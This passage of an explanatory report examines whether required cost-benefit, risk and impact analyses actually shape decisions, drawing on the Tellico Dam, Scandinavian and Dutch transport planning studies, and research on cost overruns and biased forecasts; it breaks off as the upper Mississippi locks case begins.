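# Whether Mandatory Cost-Benefit, Risk and Impact Analysis Constrains Decisions about Risky Technologies

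## What is required analysis, and when does it constrain a decision?

Many governments require officials to analyse a proposal before a large public work, a safety rule or a hazardous activity can go ahead. Some requirements call for a sum of gains and losses in money, others for an estimate of danger or a written account of likely effects. They also differ in whether officials may still approve a proposal after a bad result. The practice developed around dams, roads and pollution rules. A bill now before the US Congress would extend it to frontier AI models, meaning general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time. The bill would require a model's anticipated benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk.

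The Tellico Dam in Tennessee failed a strict requirement of this sort. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal development agency, had nearly finished the dam when the courts stopped work on it. The reservoir would have destroyed the only known habitat of the snail darter, a fish protected by the Endangered Species Act. Congress then created a committee of senior officials that could exempt a project from the Act. According to the Department of the Interior's *Endangered Species Committee Completes Report on Grayrocks and Tellico* (1979), the committee could grant an exemption only if it found that the project had no "reasonable and prudent" alternative, that its benefits would "clearly outweigh" those of alternatives that conserved the species, and that it was in the public interest.

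The committee met on 23 January 1979. Its staff had estimated that finishing the dam would bring benefits of $6.5 million a year and costs of $7.2 million (Department of the Interior 1979). The alternative, in which TVA would remove the earthen part of the dam and develop the valley around a free-flowing river, had benefits of $5.1 million and costs of $6.2 million. Charles Schultze, who chaired the President's Council of Economic Advisers, pointed out that the project was 95 percent complete and that even the cost of finishing it exceeded the benefits, so "it doesn't pay". All seven members voted to refuse the exemption. The test bound the committee but not Congress, which exempted Tellico later that year. According to TVA's *Telling the Story of Tellico*, Senator Howard Baker of Tennessee attached the exemption to a spending bill, President Carter signed it, and the gates closed on 29 November.

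### Three kinds of analysis

Cost-benefit analysis adds up the expected gains and losses of a decision in money, so that officials can compare them. The Tellico staff did this for electricity, flood control, recreation and farming. They described the snail darter and more than 200 sites of aboriginal occupation in the valley alongside the totals, without pricing them. Under HM Treasury's *The Green Book (2026)*, the UK government's guidance on appraising proposals, analysts likewise price what they can and report the rest in words or physical quantities.

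A risk assessment estimates what could go wrong, how likely it is and how bad it would be. On the same day as Tellico, the committee considered the Grayrocks Dam in Wyoming, which would store cooling water for a coal-fired power station. The Fish and Wildlife Service had estimated that Grayrocks and four other projects would together take nearly a fifth of the Platte River's flow by 2000, and that the loss would damage or destroy a resting place of the whooping crane, a species with about 115 birds left in the wild. The estimate did not cover whether the electricity was worth that danger.

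An impact assessment is a required report on a proposal's effects, but it need not express them in money or numbers. The environmental impact statement is the best-known example. The names overlap in practice, because the "regulatory impact analysis" that US agencies prepare for a new rule normally includes a cost-benefit analysis. The Mercatus Center's *A Primer on Regulatory Impact Analysis* lists the other parts as a description of the problem, a statement of the outcome sought and a discussion of alternative remedies.

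### A worked example

Suppose a town is considering a flood barrier that would cost $10 million today and last 30 years. Each year there is a 2 percent chance of a serious flood, which would do $20 million of damage. Expected value is the sum of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, so the expected loss is 0.02 × $20 million, or $400,000 a year. If the barrier would stop the flood entirely, its expected benefit is $400,000 a year.

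Analysts count a benefit that arrives later as worth less than the same benefit now. The discount rate is the yearly percentage by which they reduce it: at a rate *r*, they divide a sum due in *t* years by (1 + *r*)^*t*. The UK rate for short-term proposals is 3.5 percent after inflation, according to HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting*. At that rate a dollar due in 30 years counts as about 36 cents, and thirty yearly benefits of $400,000 come to $7.36 million. With B and C for the benefits and costs of each year, two summary figures follow:

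Net present value = Σ (B_t − C_t) / (1 + r)^t

Benefit-cost ratio = Σ B_t / (1 + r)^t ÷ Σ C_t / (1 + r)^t

The barrier's net present value is $7.36 million minus $10 million, a loss of $2.64 million. Its benefit-cost ratio is 0.74, and a ratio below 1 means costs exceed benefits.

The calculation so far leaves out deaths. To include them, analysts use the value of a statistical life, which is the amount used for preventing one expected death. They derive it from what people pay for small cuts in risk. If 100,000 people would each pay $96 to lower their chance of dying by 1 in 100,000, together they would pay $9.6 million to prevent one expected death. The US Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* (2016) gives $9.6 million as the official figure for 2015. If each flood would kill one person on average, the barrier prevents 0.02 deaths a year, worth $192,000, and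 it now passes.

The result also depends on the baseline, which is what the analyst assumes will happen if the proposal does not go ahead. Suppose the county is going to raise the riverbanks anyway, which will halve the chance of a flood. The barrier then prevents half as much harm, so it fails the test again.

| Case | Benefit per year | Present value of benefits | Net present value | Benefit-cost ratio |
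|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property only | $400,000 | $7.36m | −$2.64m | 0.74 |
| Property and lives | $592,000 | $10.89m | +$0.89m | 1.09 |
| Property and lives, riverbanks raised anyway | $296,000 | $5.44m | −$4.56m | 0.54 |

All three rows depend on the 2 percent figure. A town can take it from its flood records, but a new technology has no comparable records.

The baseline mattered at Tellico too. According to GAO's *The Tennessee Valley Authority's Tellico Dam Project* (1977), an audit for Congress, TVA had committed about $103 million by February 1977 and expected to need only $13 million to $19 million more. The committee's staff left out the money already spent because it was gone whether or not the dam opened. But they charged the project $4 million a year for keeping the land, which TVA had bought but could still sell for around $40 million.

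### Where the requirements came from

The *Flood Control Act, 1936* contains an early version of required analysis. In it, Congress declared that the federal government should improve rivers for flood control if the benefits "to whomsoever they may accrue" exceeded the estimated costs. The phrase meant counting benefits to everyone, whether or not the Treasury earned any money back. It also made no distinction between a benefit to many poor households and an equal one to a few large landowners. Congress stated what the government should do but did not explicitly ban projects whose benefits fell short of their costs.

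The National Environmental Policy Act, which took effect in 1970, requires federal agencies to publish a detailed statement of environmental effects and alternatives before taking a major action that would significantly affect the environment. Agencies do not have to assign monetary values or choose the least harmful option.

Economic review of regulation began as a measure against inflation. In 1974 President Ford told agencies to prepare "inflation impact statements" for major rules. President Reagan went much further in 1981 with Executive Order 12291, which told agencies not to regulate "unless the potential benefits to society from the regulation outweigh the potential costs". The order also put a small office in the President's budget agency in charge of reviewing the analyses. President Clinton replaced it in 1993 with *Executive Order #12866*, which is still in force. It allows an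 agency to adopt a rule only upon "a reasoned determination" that the rule's benefits "justify" its costs. "Justify" is looser than "outweigh", and agencies may count effects that they can describe but not measure. They must also assess the option of not regulating.

### Duties, tests and limits

Under a procedural duty, officials must carry out an analysis but need not follow its result. Courts have read the National Environmental Policy Act as imposing this kind of duty. British appraisal works the same way. The Treasury sets no minimum benefit-cost ratio, and in *Green Book Review 2025 one year on* it promised to make clear that a ratio below 1 does not automatically mean poor value for money. In April 2026 the US transport department adopted a similar rule. Its officials must explain either why a regulation's benefits outweigh its costs or why they want the regulation despite a negative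 result, according to the National Law Review's *DOT Issues Final Rule to Reinstate and Expand Agency Enforcement* (2026).

A substantive test forbids approval unless the analysis reaches a stated result. The committee that judged the Tellico Dam had to apply such a test, and the test's exact wording decided the case. Finishing the dam would have lost money, but about half a million dollars a year less than the river plan. The dam would have passed if the law had required only that it do better than the alternatives on the measured figures. But the members had to find that its benefits *clearly* outweighed those of the alternatives, and the figures were too close to support that finding.

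Executive Order 12866 is worded as a substantive test, but in practice it is closer to a procedural duty with a strong reviewer. The agency that wants the rule also determines whether it meets the test, and Congress can require a rule by law regardless of the analysis. The Congressional Research Service's *Cost-Benefit Analysis in Federal Agency Rulemaking* (2024) says that agencies do not typically decide on the outcome of the analysis alone, but also consider legal mandates and the administration's priorities.

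A risk limit is a fixed number that an activity's estimated risk may not exceed, whatever its benefits. If the limit is one death a year per million people exposed, a chemical plant with an estimated risk of two per million may not open, however useful its products are, but a plant with a risk of 0.5 per million may open even if its products are useless. The Endangered Species Act has a similar rule without a number, which forbids federal agencies to jeopardise the survival of a listed species. The courts stopped the Tellico Dam under that rule, and its benefits were weighed only in deciding whether to exempt it.

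Even a strict rule may allow exemptions. On 31 March 2026 the same committee exempted oil and gas activities in the Gulf of Mexico, where federal scientists had estimated that 51 Rice's whales remained. It acted under a clause that requires it to grant an exemption if the Secretary of Defense finds one necessary for national security. The clause does not make clear whether the committee must still make the usual findings about alternatives and benefits, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Endangered Species Committee (“God Squad”) Exemption of Oil and Gas Activities* (2026). Several groups have sued.

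### Who has to pass the test

The effect of required analysis depends on whether the law demands it for the hazardous activity or for the safeguard, because uncertainty counts against whichever one must pass the test. Suppose nobody can estimate the chance of an accident at a new chemical plant. If the plant must pass a cost-benefit test before it opens, it stays closed for lack of that estimate. If the plant can open without a test but a rule requiring a containment wall must pass one, the wall doesn't get built.

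Asbestos is the standard American case. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tried to ban it under a 1976 law that required the agency to weigh benefits and costs and choose the "least burdensome" rule. In 1991 a federal appeals court struck down the ban because of faults in the analysis, including EPA's failure to examine whether substitutes for asbestos were also dangerous. Cecot (2020) writes in *Congress and the Stability of the Cost-Benefit Analysis Consensus* that EPA gave up the attempt and afterwards barely used its power to ban any chemical. Congress amended the law in 2016, and EPA now considers cost only when choosing how to regulate a chemical, not when deciding whether it needs regulating.

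A requirement to do analysis can also apply to adopting a safeguard but not to removing one. The Trump administration has left Order 12866 in place, but since 2025 it has told agencies to repeal rules they consider unlawful and to do so without the usual benefit-cost analysis. Fraas, Lutter and Viscusi (2026) object to this in *Another Trump Turn from Reaganism*.

### How analysis constrains, and why approval rates mislead

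Outright rejection, as at Tellico, is the most visible effect of an analysis, but an analysis can also lead to redesign. The committee approved Grayrocks on condition that its owners limit the water they took, release minimum flows at set times of year and pay $7.5 million into a trust fund for the cranes' habitat. Those terms came from a lawsuit settlement, and one member, Richard Frank, said the settlement was why the committee found the case easy. The committee itself made the terms binding even if the settlement collapsed.

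Analysis can also delay a project, which may be enough to end it if its financing or political support runs out. It can deter people from making proposals at all, as happened with EPA's chemical bans after 1991. It also creates a public record that critics and courts can use. At the Tellico hearing, the most damaging document was TVA's own report on the river plan, which Tennessee's representative cited as proof that a reasonable alternative existed. Judges overturned the asbestos ban because they could read EPA's analysis and find the gaps in it.

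Most of these effects don't show up in a count of approvals and refusals. Suppose two agencies each start with 100 proposals. At the first, sponsors see early estimates and drop the 40 weakest, and the agency approves 57 of the remaining 60. At the second, sponsors adjust the figures for the 40 weakest until they look sound and submit everything, and the agency approves 95 of 100. Both agencies approve 95 percent of the proposals submitted, even though the requirement stopped at least 40 bad projects at the first and may have stopped none at the second.

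Real figures are ambiguous in the same way. The committee's chairman, Interior Secretary Cecil Andrus, said in 1979 that officials had held more than 5,000 consultations under the Endangered Species Act and that all but one or two had ended without anyone needing an exemption. He took this as proof that the process worked. Agencies may have changed their plans to protect species, which would support his conclusion, but the figures would look the same if most of the plans had never threatened a species or if the reviewers had been lenient. Early screening has a similar effect in Britain, where officials drop options that don't meet a proposal's objectives before the detailed cost-benefit analysis begins.

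The dates of an analysis and a decision sometimes reveal more about the analysis's influence than approval rates do. Congress approved and funded the Tellico dam in 1966, and construction began in 1967. The TVA analysis that found the dam worthwhile dates from 1968, according to Watkins in *The Tellico Dam Project*, so it could not have influenced the decision to start building. The analysis showed a net gain of $11.5 million a year, of which $8.1 million was for the jobs the project would create, and it included no cost for the land. Other useful evidence comes from comparing early drafts of a proposal with the final version, forecasts with what later happened, and similar decisions made with and without the requirement for analysis.

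## Do public works with poor benefit-cost results get rejected?

Roads and railways provide the best statistical evidence on whether a poor benefit-cost result stops a project. Transport agencies analyse hundreds of proposals by the same method and can afford only some of them, so researchers can compare the results for chosen projects with those for the rest. In most countries, they have found a weak connection or none between a project's result and whether it was chosen. The main exceptions are choices made by civil servants in Sweden around 2009 and in California in the 1950s and 1960s. Sweden, Norway and the Netherlands require the analysis but do not require decisions to follow its result.

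### Sweden's plan for 2010–2021

Sweden revises its national list of road and rail investments about every five years. For the 2010–2021 list, the government told its road and rail administrations to give cost-benefit analysis more weight than in earlier plans. Eliasson and Lundberg (2010), in *Do cost-benefit analyses influence transport investment decisions?*, compared the results of the analyses with the choices that followed. They had chaired the committee that standardised the method and ensured the analyses were done.

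Of almost 700 proposals, 479 received a complete analysis. The government had required at the outset that 90 of these go into the plan. The two administrations and the regional bodies then added about 150 that fitted the budget. They chose about 70 more in case the budget turned out to be 15 percent larger, and left out the rest.

Swedish planners rank projects by the net benefit/investment ratio, which is the net present value divided by the cost of construction. If a road costs 100 million kronor to build and its later benefits, net of upkeep, have a present value of 141 million, its net present value is 41 million and its ratio is 0.41. A project breaks even at a ratio of 0, whereas the ordinary benefit-cost ratio breaks even at 1. A ratio below −1 means the project would do more harm than good even if construction were free.

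| Group of projects | Number | Average ratio | Average weighted by cost | Share with a negative ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All analysed proposals | 479 | 0.41 | not given | 43% |
| Chosen by the government at the outset | 90 | 0.45 | 0.0 | 39% |
| Added by planners | 152 | 0.91 | 0.7 | 24% |
| Added by planners for a larger budget | 74 | 0.21 | 0.1 | 43% |
| Left out | 163 | 0.01 | −0.2 | 62% |

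Another table in the paper gives 149, 71 and 169 for the last three groups, but the difference is too small to affect the averages much.

A random draw from the whole list would have averaged 0.41, so the government did barely better than chance. The planners' additions averaged more than twice that. Eliasson and Lundberg also modelled the probability that a project would enter the plan. A higher ratio clearly improved a project's chances with the planners but had little or no effect on the government's choices, though the government did avoid the very worst projects to some extent.

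The planners, however, controlled only roughly a quarter of the basic budget, and this was where analysis had its clearest influence. Their additions cost 41 billion kronor, compared with 115 billion for the government's 90 projects. The analysts estimated that the benefits of the government's projects were about equal to their cost, while the benefits of the planners' additions exceeded their cost by nearly 30 billion.

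The comparison is somewhat unfair to the government. Most of its projects came from the previous plan and were already under construction or close to it, and ministers wanted work that could start quickly because of the economic downturn. A partly built road can be worth finishing even if the total costs of the project exceed its benefits. Eliasson and Lundberg suggest that the politicians may have taken cost-benefit analysis seriously but been unwilling to break earlier promises, though the data are also consistent with indifference to the analysis.

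Overall, too, selection was only loosely related to benefit-cost results. The plan left out about a quarter of the projects with ratios above 1 and included more than 40 percent of those with negative ratios.

### Norway and the Netherlands

*Does Benefit-Cost Efficiency Influence Transport Investment Decisions?* (Eliasson, Börjesson and colleagues, 2015) compares road decisions in Sweden and Norway, which plan their roads in similar ways. In Norway, neither benefits nor costs seemed to affect which projects went ahead. *Economic Analysis and Investment Priorities in Sweden's Transport Sector* (Andersson, Hultkrantz and colleagues, 2018) reports scores from that comparison on a scale where 0 percent is a random selection and 100 percent is the selection with the greatest total benefit. The Swedish administration's selection scored 61 percent, Swedish politicians' selection scored below zero,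 and Norway's final selection scored close to zero.

Norway's parliament had let weak projects through for years. The road plan for 1994–97 contained 17 new projects with a benefit-cost ratio below 1, at a total cost of more than 2 billion kroner. *Some Norwegian Politicians' Use of Cost-Benefit Analysis* (Nyborg 1996) reports that the only criticism from the parliament's transport committee came from one member, who thought one of the projects unnecessary.

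The Dutch government made cost-benefit analysis compulsory for large transport projects in 2000. *Relating cost-benefit analysis results with transport project decisions in the Netherlands* (Annema, Frenken and colleagues, 2017) covers 106 analyses from 2000 to 2012. These analyses included 454 variants, which are different designs for the same project or policy. One plan to widen the roads around Schiphol airport had 16 variants.

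Politicians approved 30 percent of project variants with a positive net present value and 17 percent of those with a negative one, excluding undecided cases and road pricing. Once Annema and colleagues controlled for project type, geographical scale and the number of rival variants, they no longer found a significant link between net present value and approval. But politicians were more likely to keep variants with a positive value under consideration and less likely to reject them.

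These results bear only indirectly on whether bad projects get stopped. When officials compare 16 designs for one road, they can build at most one, so most designs are rejected however good they are. Designs with few rivals were much more likely to be approved. A government might also choose the second-best design for a worthwhile road, which would weaken the statistical link between benefit-cost results and approval without wasting much money. The estimate is also too imprecise to rule out a modest effect.

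Annema and colleagues also sorted the variants into five groups of similar variants. Politicians approved only 3 percent of a group of very large projects, which had an average cost of €3.3 billion and an average net loss of €0.8 billion. But the group with the highest approval rate, 46 percent, also had an average net loss, of €0.4 billion on an average cost of €1.4 billion. The expense of the largest projects may have put politicians off more than their poor returns did.

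Dutch politicians rejected all 50 road-pricing variants that analysts examined, including toll roads, even though the analysts found positive values for 85 percent of them. The variants came from only 11 reports, so they represent a handful of political decisions. Still, a good result doesn't oblige politicians to act, and charging drivers is unpopular. Annema and colleagues left these variants out of their statistical models because including them would have distorted the estimates. The models therefore probably overstate how closely Dutch transport policy as a whole followed the analyses.

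### Civil servants and politicians

McFadden (1976), in *The Revealed Preferences of a Government Bureaucracy*, studied how California's Division of Highways chose freeway routes and inferred the decision rule that best explained its choices. A review by Annema and colleagues reports that economic criteria, particularly the benefit-cost ratio, explained most of the decisions from 1958 to 1966. But the later studies in the review, including those of Norwegian regions, 68 British road schemes and applicants for US federal transport grants, found a limited link or none between benefit-cost results and decisions.

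In McFadden's case, as in the Swedish planners' choices, officials were comparing options of the same kind. The decision was also narrower than most of the later ones, because finding the best route for a freeway does not show that the freeway should be built.

Norway is an exception to the apparent pattern that civil servants follow cost-benefit results and politicians don't. In *Highway investment planning*, Sager compared the projects that the Norwegian roads directorate recommended for 2014–2023 with those that the government adopted. Fewer than 4 percent of the projects were added or removed at that stage. So if the final list bore no relation to the cost-benefit results, the directorate's list didn't either.

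Sager attributes the problem to how proposals arise. Municipal councils must approve the plans for national roads in their areas, but the state and toll-paying drivers pay for them, so a council has an incentive to ask for a tunnel where a surface road would do. The roads administration's regional offices adopt many of these requests. A proposal then tends to move up the queue as it ages, and if local politicians back it for long enough, it will very likely get built. The directorate also tries to anticipate what ministers will accept. The transport ministry complained to a consultancy that the administration sometimes worked expected compromises into its expert advice instead of stating its own position first.

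Sager points out that the economist James Odeck found the same pattern in the plan for 1990–93, which officials drew up when oil revenue was still modest. This suggests that oil wealth doesn't explain why Norwegians ignore the results.

Swedish planners haven't always followed the results either. According to Andersson and colleagues, a study of the 1985 national programme found that the results had only a weak influence on it. The government's later insistence on analysis and its decision to make road and rail figures comparable may have helped. Instructions alone aren't enough, since Norwegian ministers and committees have also repeatedly asked for analysis to count. In the working version of their Norwegian and Swedish comparison, Eliasson, Börjesson and colleagues (2014) argued that civil servants should keep preparing efficient proposals even if politicians mostly care about other things,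 because otherwise politicians who do want good value will have nothing to choose from.

Eliasson and colleagues also found that governments in both countries tended to favour regions where they had strong local support. In Norway this bias can't have been very large, because the government changed so little of the directorate's list. *Political Preferences and Transport Infrastructure*, by Fajgelbaum, Gaubert and colleagues (2023), suggests that political support had a much stronger effect on California's high-speed railway, which voters approved in a referendum in 2008. The researchers used an economic model to estimate how much each neighbourhood stood to gain, and found that support for the railway rose with the expected gain. They then compared the planned network with alternative designs and concluded that the planners had put a high value on political support. The study covers the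 design of one very large project, so it doesn't show how the state treats ordinary roads.

### Screening, trimming and delay

Analysis can keep out the worst projects even where it has little influence on the choice among good ones. In Sweden, the ratio of net benefits to costs mattered most when it was below zero. Eliasson and Lundberg's equation for national projects implies that a project with a ratio of −1 had about a 1 percent chance of entering the plan, while one that just broke even had a 30 percent chance. The chance rises to 55 percent at a ratio of 1, but only to 62 percent at a ratio of 2. Catherine Kotake, a rail planner, told them that the main concern had been to avoid including too many loss-making projects.

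Some Norwegian politicians also used the ratio as a sign that a project needed a closer look. Nyborg interviewed all 16 people who had sat on the parliament's transport committee in 1993, and for five of them she could identify a project on which the analysis had affected their attitude. But a closer look didn't always lead to action. Two Conservatives had noticed a ratio of about 0.2 for a bridge and tunnel to Ytre Bremanger, an island with 1,800 inhabitants. One was strongly against the project but deferred to local opinion. The other heard that the minister wanted it and decided it was too small to fight over. The committee did not object to the project.

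Analysis can also change a project before anyone decides on it. When the Swedish rail administration asked its regions for their priorities, their list would have cost three to four times the expected budget. The administration then had the regions look for cheaper ways to solve the same problems. Kotake's impression was that the scaled-down projects had almost the same benefits at considerably lower cost. Eliasson and Lundberg call this "trimming" and attribute it to planners knowing that officials would use the benefit-cost ratio to set priorities.

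Trimming projects could be the requirement's most valuable effect, but approval figures don't measure it and the other evidence is weak. That evidence consists of planners' recollections, without figures for the projects before and after the changes. The budget also covered only a third of the list, which would have forced some savings anyway. One planner said that the regions already knew how to design cost-effective roads, perhaps because the road administration had used such analyses for longer.

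Trimming a project also requires someone to consider a cheaper version. Eliasson and Lundberg found that planners far too often studied only one solution to a problem. If the problem is serious enough, politicians will accept that solution even if its costs exceed its benefits. Andersson and colleagues cite the rail link from Malmö to the Öresund bridge, where planners presented no surface route that dealt with the existing line's problems. That left a very expensive tunnel as the only politically feasible choice.

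Poor benefit-cost results can also delay a project, as with a planned Swedish high-speed railway. Around 2008, a majority in parliament seemed to support linking the country's three largest cities, at an estimated cost of about 100 billion kronor. The estimate later quadrupled, and three official studies found that the costs would exceed the benefits. By 2018, successive governments had put off the final decision, and some parties that had supported the railway had become less keen on it, citing the analyses. Andersson and colleagues count this as a real influence on politics, though in 2016 the government had told its transport agency to include some sections in the next plan.

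Large projects can also bypass the usual comparison. The high-speed lines had no published analysis in the 2010–2021 process, partly because they would have used up the whole budget. A 15-billion-krona package for Gothenburg was added to the 2014–2023 programme at the last moment, after the public consultation had ended. It had a negative ratio and displaced several other projects. The government was entitled to add it, but critics had no chance to use the figures against it.

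Having an analysis may even help a weak project. Jussila Hammes and Nilsson (2015) found that whether an analysis existed was one factor explaining the volume of transport investment in Swedish municipalities. Andersson and colleagues describe a later version of this research, in which projects with an analysis were more likely to be selected even when the result was negative. A completed study may make a proposal look respectable, or planners may analyse the projects they already expect to build, in which case the analysis doesn't affect the outcome.

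### The reasons politicians give

Defenders of loss-making projects most often argue that the analysis leaves out important effects, and sometimes they are right. The Swedish method, for example, didn't price the pleasanter streets a town gets when a bypass takes traffic away, even though they were the reason for building the bypass. Standard traffic models also handle severe congestion badly. For one Stockholm project, the ratio rose from −0.4 to 14 when analysts used a more detailed simulation.

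The Swedish analysts had to judge whether each project's result would be positive or negative if they could measure every effect properly. Among the projects in the national plan with negative results, they thought about 4 percent would turn positive, were unsure about another 30 percent, and expected the remaining two-thirds or so to stay negative. Because they had done the analyses themselves, they may have had too much faith in their method, but their judgement suggests that omitted effects explain only a minority of the bad projects included in the plan.

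Norwegian politicians have made more technical complaints. Many want analysts to count wider economic gains, such as higher productivity when firms are better connected, to place more value on punctual journeys, and to use a lower discount rate. The Progress Party wants to drop a 20 percent surcharge that analysts add for the economic cost of taxation. Sager observes that all these changes would make more projects look worthwhile. They would do much less to justify choosing a weak project over a strong one, because there are already more worthwhile projects under the existing method than the budget can fund.

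The Norwegian government's choices don't seem to reflect a greater concern for safety, climate or nature than the official prices imply, though politicians might reasonably have one. Planners there had drawn up an alternative list of projects chosen for the highest return. According to Sager, it did as well as the government's list or better on safety, climate, business and unspoilt nature. It took more farmland but was worth about 40 billion kroner more. Swedish planners seem to have given safety less weight than the official price implies. Fewer accidents were the largest benefit of 12 of the 20 best projects they left out.

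Fairness between regions is a stronger reason. A standard analysis counts an hour saved in the capital the same as an hour saved in a fishing village, so it favours places with more traffic. Halse and Fridstrøm (2019), in *Explaining low economic return on road investments*, studied 267 candidate projects for Norway's 2010 plan and 220 for its 2014 plan. Benefit-cost ratios were lower in remote, mountainous and coastal municipalities. They calculated that if Norway built every project with a positive result, most of the money would go to areas of middling remoteness. The planners' actual proposal for 2014 gave the most to the least central fifth of the population. Providing good roads in remote areas therefore requires accepting some projects that fail the test.

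But fairness between counties can't fully explain the choices. When Odeck looked at choices within individual counties in the 1990–93 plan, projects with higher benefit-cost ratios still had no better chance of being selected. Swedish planners, by contrast, favoured big-city regions over sparsely populated ones, partly because they believed the method missed more of the benefits in cities.

Official explanations are a poor guide to why a benefit-cost result was set aside, because politicians give some reasons only in private. The 1994–97 Norwegian plan included a tunnel to Magerøya, the island where tourists visit the North Cape, with a benefit-cost ratio of 0.5. Of the 16 committee members Nyborg interviewed, 11 said they were against it or sceptical, but it went ahead. A Labour member explained that a prominent colleague had promised the tunnel during an election campaign and that the party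 had supported it out of loyalty. A Conservative said that there were no better alternatives in that county. Sager notes that in its published plans the government never gives reasons of this kind for including an unprofitable road, and cites only technical and professional ones.

In *Dutch politicians' attitudes towards Cost-Benefit Analysis*, Mouter (2017) found that politicians approved of the method as long as the analysts were impartial, though they complained that it could kill political debate. They have some reason to be cautious about the figures, since Andersson and colleagues consider underestimated construction costs the main weakness of the Swedish analyses. But underestimating costs makes projects look better than they are, so it justifies doubting good results but not approving projects whose costs exceed their benefits even on optimistic figures.

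## Are the forecasts bent before the decision is made?

The costs and benefits of an unbuilt project are forecasts, and the body that wants the project often makes them. It can therefore satisfy a requirement for analysis by changing the forecast instead of the project. The flood barrier in the earlier example fails, with a benefit-cost ratio of 0.74, if the yearly chance of a flood is assumed to be 2 percent. At 3 percent the ratio is 1.10 and the barrier passes, and it might take decades to show that 3 percent was wrong. An analysis of a railway contains dozens of such figures, so an analyst can adjust several of them slightly in the project's favor without lying outright about any.

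### How far costs and traffic miss the forecast

*Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, 2002) compares the final construction costs of 258 road, rail, bridge and tunnel projects in 20 countries, worth $90 billion, with the estimates that decision-makers had when they chose to build. The inflation-adjusted final cost was higher in 86 percent of cases.

Their 2005 paper, *How (In)accurate Are Demand Forecasts in Public Works Projects?*, covers 210 projects. More than nine in ten rail forecasts were too high, and 84 percent of the railways had traffic more than 20 percent below forecast. Flyvbjerg's *Survival of the Unfittest* (2009) reports that road traffic, by contrast, was slightly above forecast on average, although half of the road forecasts were more than 20 percent too high or too low.

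| Measure | Average difference from forecast | Standard deviation (spread), percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Cost, rail | +44.7% | 38 |
| Cost, bridges and tunnels | +33.8% | 62 |
| Cost, roads | +20.4% | 30 |
| Cost, all projects | +28% | 39 |
| Traffic, rail | −51.4% | 28 |
| Traffic, roads | +9.5% | not given |

Errors of this size can turn a forecast net benefit into a net loss. If a railway's benefits are proportional to its passengers and construction is its only cost, the average rail errors in passenger and cost forecasts would reduce its benefit-cost ratio from a forecast 2 to an actual figure of about 0.67.

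Other researchers have found much smaller overruns. Odeck found an average overrun of 7.9 percent for Norwegian roads, according to *Cost overruns in Large-Scale Transportation Infrastructure Projects* (2013), a review of earlier studies. *Characteristics of Cost Overruns for Dutch Transport Infrastructure Projects* (2013) reports an average of 16.5 percent in the Netherlands, with costs below the estimate about as often as above it. Chapman's 2024 study of Swedish roads and railways reports a typical overrun of 2.7 percent and says that 93 percent of the road projects achieved their intended benefits.

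Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of starting estimate. *Cost overruns of infrastructure projects* (Eliasson, 2024) tracked Swedish projects from when they first appeared in the national plan. Estimated costs rose by almost 60 percent on average before a project was ready to start. Among 276 projects finished between 2004 and 2022, the final cost was on average only 4 percent above the estimate at the government's formal go-ahead. These figures are adjusted for construction prices, which rose faster than general inflation, so the increases in real terms were larger. Dutch project costs also rose mainly before construction began, but Eliasson cites an Italian study in which the large overruns came during construction.

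A low overrun after the go-ahead is therefore weak evidence that the decision was well informed. Sweden rarely drops a project once it is in the plan, so the real choice is based on the early estimate. Eliasson, who also works for the Swedish Transport Administration, considers this early commitment the underlying cause of the problem. Landowners and municipalities know that the state won't abandon the project, so they can demand expensive additions in return for cooperating.

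### Lies, optimism or selection

Flyvbjerg and colleagues argued that the main cause was "strategic misrepresentation", or lying. They reasoned that honest errors would produce about as many overestimates as underestimates, and that honest forecasters would have improved with practice, yet they found no improvement over 70 years. They also rejected optimism as the main cause, because a whole profession was unlikely to deceive itself for that long when it could check its past results. Sponsors, however, gain from a low estimate and seldom suffer for it.

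Flyvbjerg and colleagues took their direct evidence of intent from the planning scholar Martin Wachs, who had interviewed officials and consultants working on American transit schemes. Planners, engineers and economists told him that they had "cooked" forecasts to satisfy their superiors. One had repeatedly lowered a project's cost estimates and raised its passenger forecasts for a local politician. But Wachs had few cases, and Flyvbjerg's team conceded that their own statistics did not conclusively prove that lying was the main cause.

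*Cost overruns and demand shortfalls* (Eliasson and Fosgerau, 2013) describes a flaw in the statistical part of the argument. Suppose ten possible roads would each cost $100 million. Honest analysts estimate five of them at $80 million and five at $120 million, so the average estimate is correct. The government builds the five that look cheap, and every one of them overruns by 25 percent. Nobody discovers the five overestimates because those roads are never built.

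Let *X* be a project's true net benefit and *Y* the forecast. The forecasts are unbiased if the average of *Y* − *X* over all candidates is zero. Even then, if a higher *Y* makes a project more likely to go ahead, the average of *Y* − *X* among the chosen projects is above zero. Auction theorists call the same effect the winner's curse, because the bidder who most overestimates an object's value tends to win.

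To see how large the effect could be, Eliasson and Fosgerau took 461 proposals for Sweden's 2010–2021 plan, treated their listed costs and benefits as the truth, and added random errors. They then picked the 100 proposals with the highest apparent benefit-cost ratios. Errors with a standard deviation of 30 percent produced average cost overruns and benefit shortfalls of about 15 percent. Raising the standard deviation to 50 percent increased both to about 30 percent. Overruns as large as those in most studies could thus arise without deliberate bias in the forecasts. Selecting projects by these noisy estimates still gave much better results than choosing at random.

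The simulation assumes that officials choose strictly by benefit-cost ratio, which they seldom do. Eliasson and Fosgerau reply that cost by itself nearly always matters and that sponsors discard many ideas before anyone publishes an analysis. Their explanation is plausible for costs but less complete for traffic. Choosing projects whose traffic forecasts happened to be too high should produce shortfalls on roads as well as railways, yet road traffic slightly exceeded its forecasts. Rail schemes more often have to compete for grants or win a public vote, which gives their sponsors a stronger reason to exaggerate.

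Optimism could also explain the overruns. Flyvbjerg gave it more weight in later work, and a city that builds one railway in a generation may have little experience to learn from. Eliasson doubts that anyone can separate the causes with the available data. Overruns alone can't show whether people deliberately skewed a particular forecast. Investigators need internal documents to establish that, and they obtained them in one American case.

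### The upper Mississippi locks

The US Army Corps of Engineers plans and builds most federal river works. In 1993 it began studying whether to lengthen locks on the upper Mississippi and Illinois rivers. Most of the locks were 600 feet long, while a full tow of 15 barges is nearly 1,200 feet, so crews had to take each full tow through in two parts. Longer locks would end that delay at a cost of about $1 billion.

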